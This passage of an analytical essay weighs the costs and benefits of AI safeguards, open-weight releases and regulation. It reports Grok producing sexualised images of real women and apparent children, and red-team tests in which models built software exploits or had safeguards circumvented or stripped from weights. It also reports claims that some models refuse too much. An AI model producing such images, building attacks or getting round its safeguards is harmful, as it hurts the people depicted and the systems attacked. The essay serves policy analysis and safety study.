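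The order relied on the same 2018 law that the Pentagon used to exclude Anthropic, whose models it thought refused too much. The law lets the government exclude suppliers it doesn't trust, whether they have too few safeguards or too many.

### Grok's images

Elon Musk's company xAI is a better example of a developer skipping a safeguard that its rivals had. Around New Year 2026, users of Musk's social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women to make them appear almost naked, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

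Regulators responded within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, Britain's media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and the European Commission opened another before the end of January. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then said in mid-January that it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. Government pressure led xAI to adopt this restriction in about two weeks, after competition had failed to do so.

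Market-share figures show no sign that customers penalised xAI. The analytics firm Apptopia put Grok's share of the American chatbot market at 17.8% in January, up from 14% in December. X promotes Grok heavily, so the growth doesn't prove that the images attracted users, and some people may have left in disgust while more joined. On 12 January, in the middle of the scandal, Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would put Grok on its networks.

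The people in the photographs were neither buyers nor sellers, and it didn't help them that ChatGPT would have refused the same request. In this case, one defector was enough to undo the protection that other developers' safeguards provided. People had been able to make such pictures for years with open-weight image models and specialised apps, but the number of images rose sharply when a popular service let users create one by typing a reply. A safeguard that only makes misuse less convenient can therefore prevent a lot of harm, even if determined people can get around it.

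### Whether restraint is pointless if the capability is available anyway

The argument against costly safeguards at the frontier starts from how quickly open-weight models catch up. Suppose a developer releases a model with strict filters, and an open-weight model matches it five months later. From then on, attackers use the open model, and the filters inconvenience only honest customers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack has a 10% chance of success without AI, 20% with the best open-weight model and 30% with an unfiltered frontier model. If no open model existed, perfect filters on the frontier model would reduce the attacker's chance from 30% to 10%. With the open model available, they reduce it only to 20%, which is half the benefit. Once an open model matches that frontier model, the filters no longer reduce this attacker's chance of success.

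Comparisons of raw ability understate the problem, because attackers need the strongest model that will help them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark. GLM-5.2 did a little better in CAISI's tests, refusing most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to develop an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) when the request didn't mention a crime.

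One reply is that closed models keep improving. By the time an open model matches this spring's best closed model, developers will have a stronger closed model with its own filters. Developers that keep their filters up to date therefore keep attackers several months behind for as long as the gap between open and closed models lasts. If the damage attackers could do doubled every six months, a five-month lag would reduce it by about 44% at any given time. The doubling time is a guess, but the lag helps more when the danger grows faster, which is also when safeguards are likely to be most expensive.

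AISI argues that the lag also gives defenders with access to the best closed models months to fix their systems before attackers get similar tools. Anthropic tried to create such a head start in April, when it gave Mythos Preview mainly to defenders. Anthropic's Jack Clark warned in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that the gap between the "controllable frontier" and the openly available one was shrinking.

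Finding a flaw early helps only if the fix reaches users in time. In an experiment that Epoch AI published in October, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that Mozilla had made public but not yet shipped to users, at about $1,000 each. Attackers can see from a published fix where the flaw was, so defenders may lose their head start before the update reaches users.

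The most capable models may also do a disproportionate share of the harm. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in Chrome's engine for running web code. It never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. But it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it could already break into a small, poorly defended network.

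GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later and did better. By Z.ai's own figures, it beat Fable 5 at finding known flaws and, among the models Z.ai tested, trailed only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at exploiting them. If we count Epoch's lag of six to seven months back from the model's release in August, GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. So Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos was probably still keeping some capabilities from attackers four months later.

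Refusals by American models may be part of the reason for the lag. The Decoder suggests distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did poorly on exploits. A company that trains its model on Claude's answers can't learn from the questions Claude refused to answer. If that is right, filters on closed models also hold back the open models that follow them, and dropping the filters would shorten the gap. Nobody has tested this directly, and Z.ai got large gains another way, by having GLM-5.3 practise on hacking tasks.

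A developer could also limit the tax by applying strict filters only to abilities that open models don't yet have. Fable's fallback does roughly this by sending flagged questions to an older model, which still answers many of them. But developers could use any open model as an excuse to loosen filters on much stronger models, and OpenAI's clause about its rivals could be read that way.

### What still protects a published model

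Anyone who has a model's weights can remove most of the safeguards that the developer trained into it. AISI adds that developers can't monitor private copies, ban users or recall the model. By contrast, xAI and Google could still repair the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro after the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways around them.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection, because the model has no hidden knowledge to uncover. *Deep Ignorance*, which found that this filtering costs little, also tested whether further training could teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models withstood training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and held out more than ten times as long as models with other protections. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it or that it finds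 with a search tool.

Filtering is much less promising for hacking, because a model that is good at repairing software is also good at finding its flaws. Z.ai writes in *GLM-5.3*, the model's description page, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it extended the model's training. This was partly because Z.ai deliberately trained the model on hacking tasks, but a developer that wants an excellent programming model would struggle to avoid making it better at hacking too.

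Developers can also test a model before publishing it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, assuming a skilled attacker would do the same. Their version was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and didn't reach the "High" danger level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also compared it with existing open models and concluded that it might be slightly more capable than them in biology.

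That comparison is reasonable for a single release, but small gains can add up over many releases. If each new open model is 2 points better than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its own adds little. After ten releases, open models are 20 points better, which is more than a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace. A developer that compared its model with what was available a year earlier would notice the difference.

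Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security companies tested it, though no law required this. Even the rivals that American companies describe as unconstrained therefore sometimes accept delays for safety. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest hacking tools. Anthropic now also waits two weeks before using a model in its own research. It can reverse that decision later, but Z.ai can't take back the weights if its testers missed something.

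### The case for open weights

In Gan's model, developers would stop racing if they all published their findings at once, but advocates of open weights usually make more practical arguments. AISI lists several benefits, though it worries about the risks. People can run an open model privately for the cost of the computing, adapt it, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research is possible only with access to the weights.

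Advocates also think open models make everyone safer. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it argued that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield". It said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, makes a similar argument from his company's experience, and says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. On this view, a filter that blocks attackers and defenders alike hurts defenders more, because most of them obey the rules and can't afford special access.

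Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't, so giving both the same tool at the same time helps the gang first. His objection is strongest for the newest abilities. Once defenders have had months to prepare, an open model gives attackers less of an advantage, and the benefits of openness matter more. Delaying the release of a model's weights would give defenders time to prepare while keeping the benefits of openness, though two weeks is short compared with the time hospitals need to update their systems.

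The American government has so far left open models out of its safety tests. In August the White House told leading companies that its voluntary programme wouldn't cover open models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Amodei wants compulsory reviews for open and closed models alike. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter against regulating open weights, but The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese ones. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, thinks the companies' safety concerns are real, but she told Tom's Hardware that the timing of their calls for a slowdown was "very suspicious", because cheap Chinese models were undercutting them.

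Officials are considering milder measures, such as making American companies disclose which Chinese models they use. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* names Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, as one company this would affect. Disclosure might embarrass Airbnb into paying more for an American model, but it wouldn't affect a criminal who has downloaded a Chinese one. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* makes the same objection to an outright ban.

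A rule would have to apply before the weights are public, and the strongest open-weight developers are in China. Graham Webster of Stanford says Chinese rules deal more with political content and social stability than with catastrophic misuse. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, but ByteDance recently set up a team to study the risks of more capable models.
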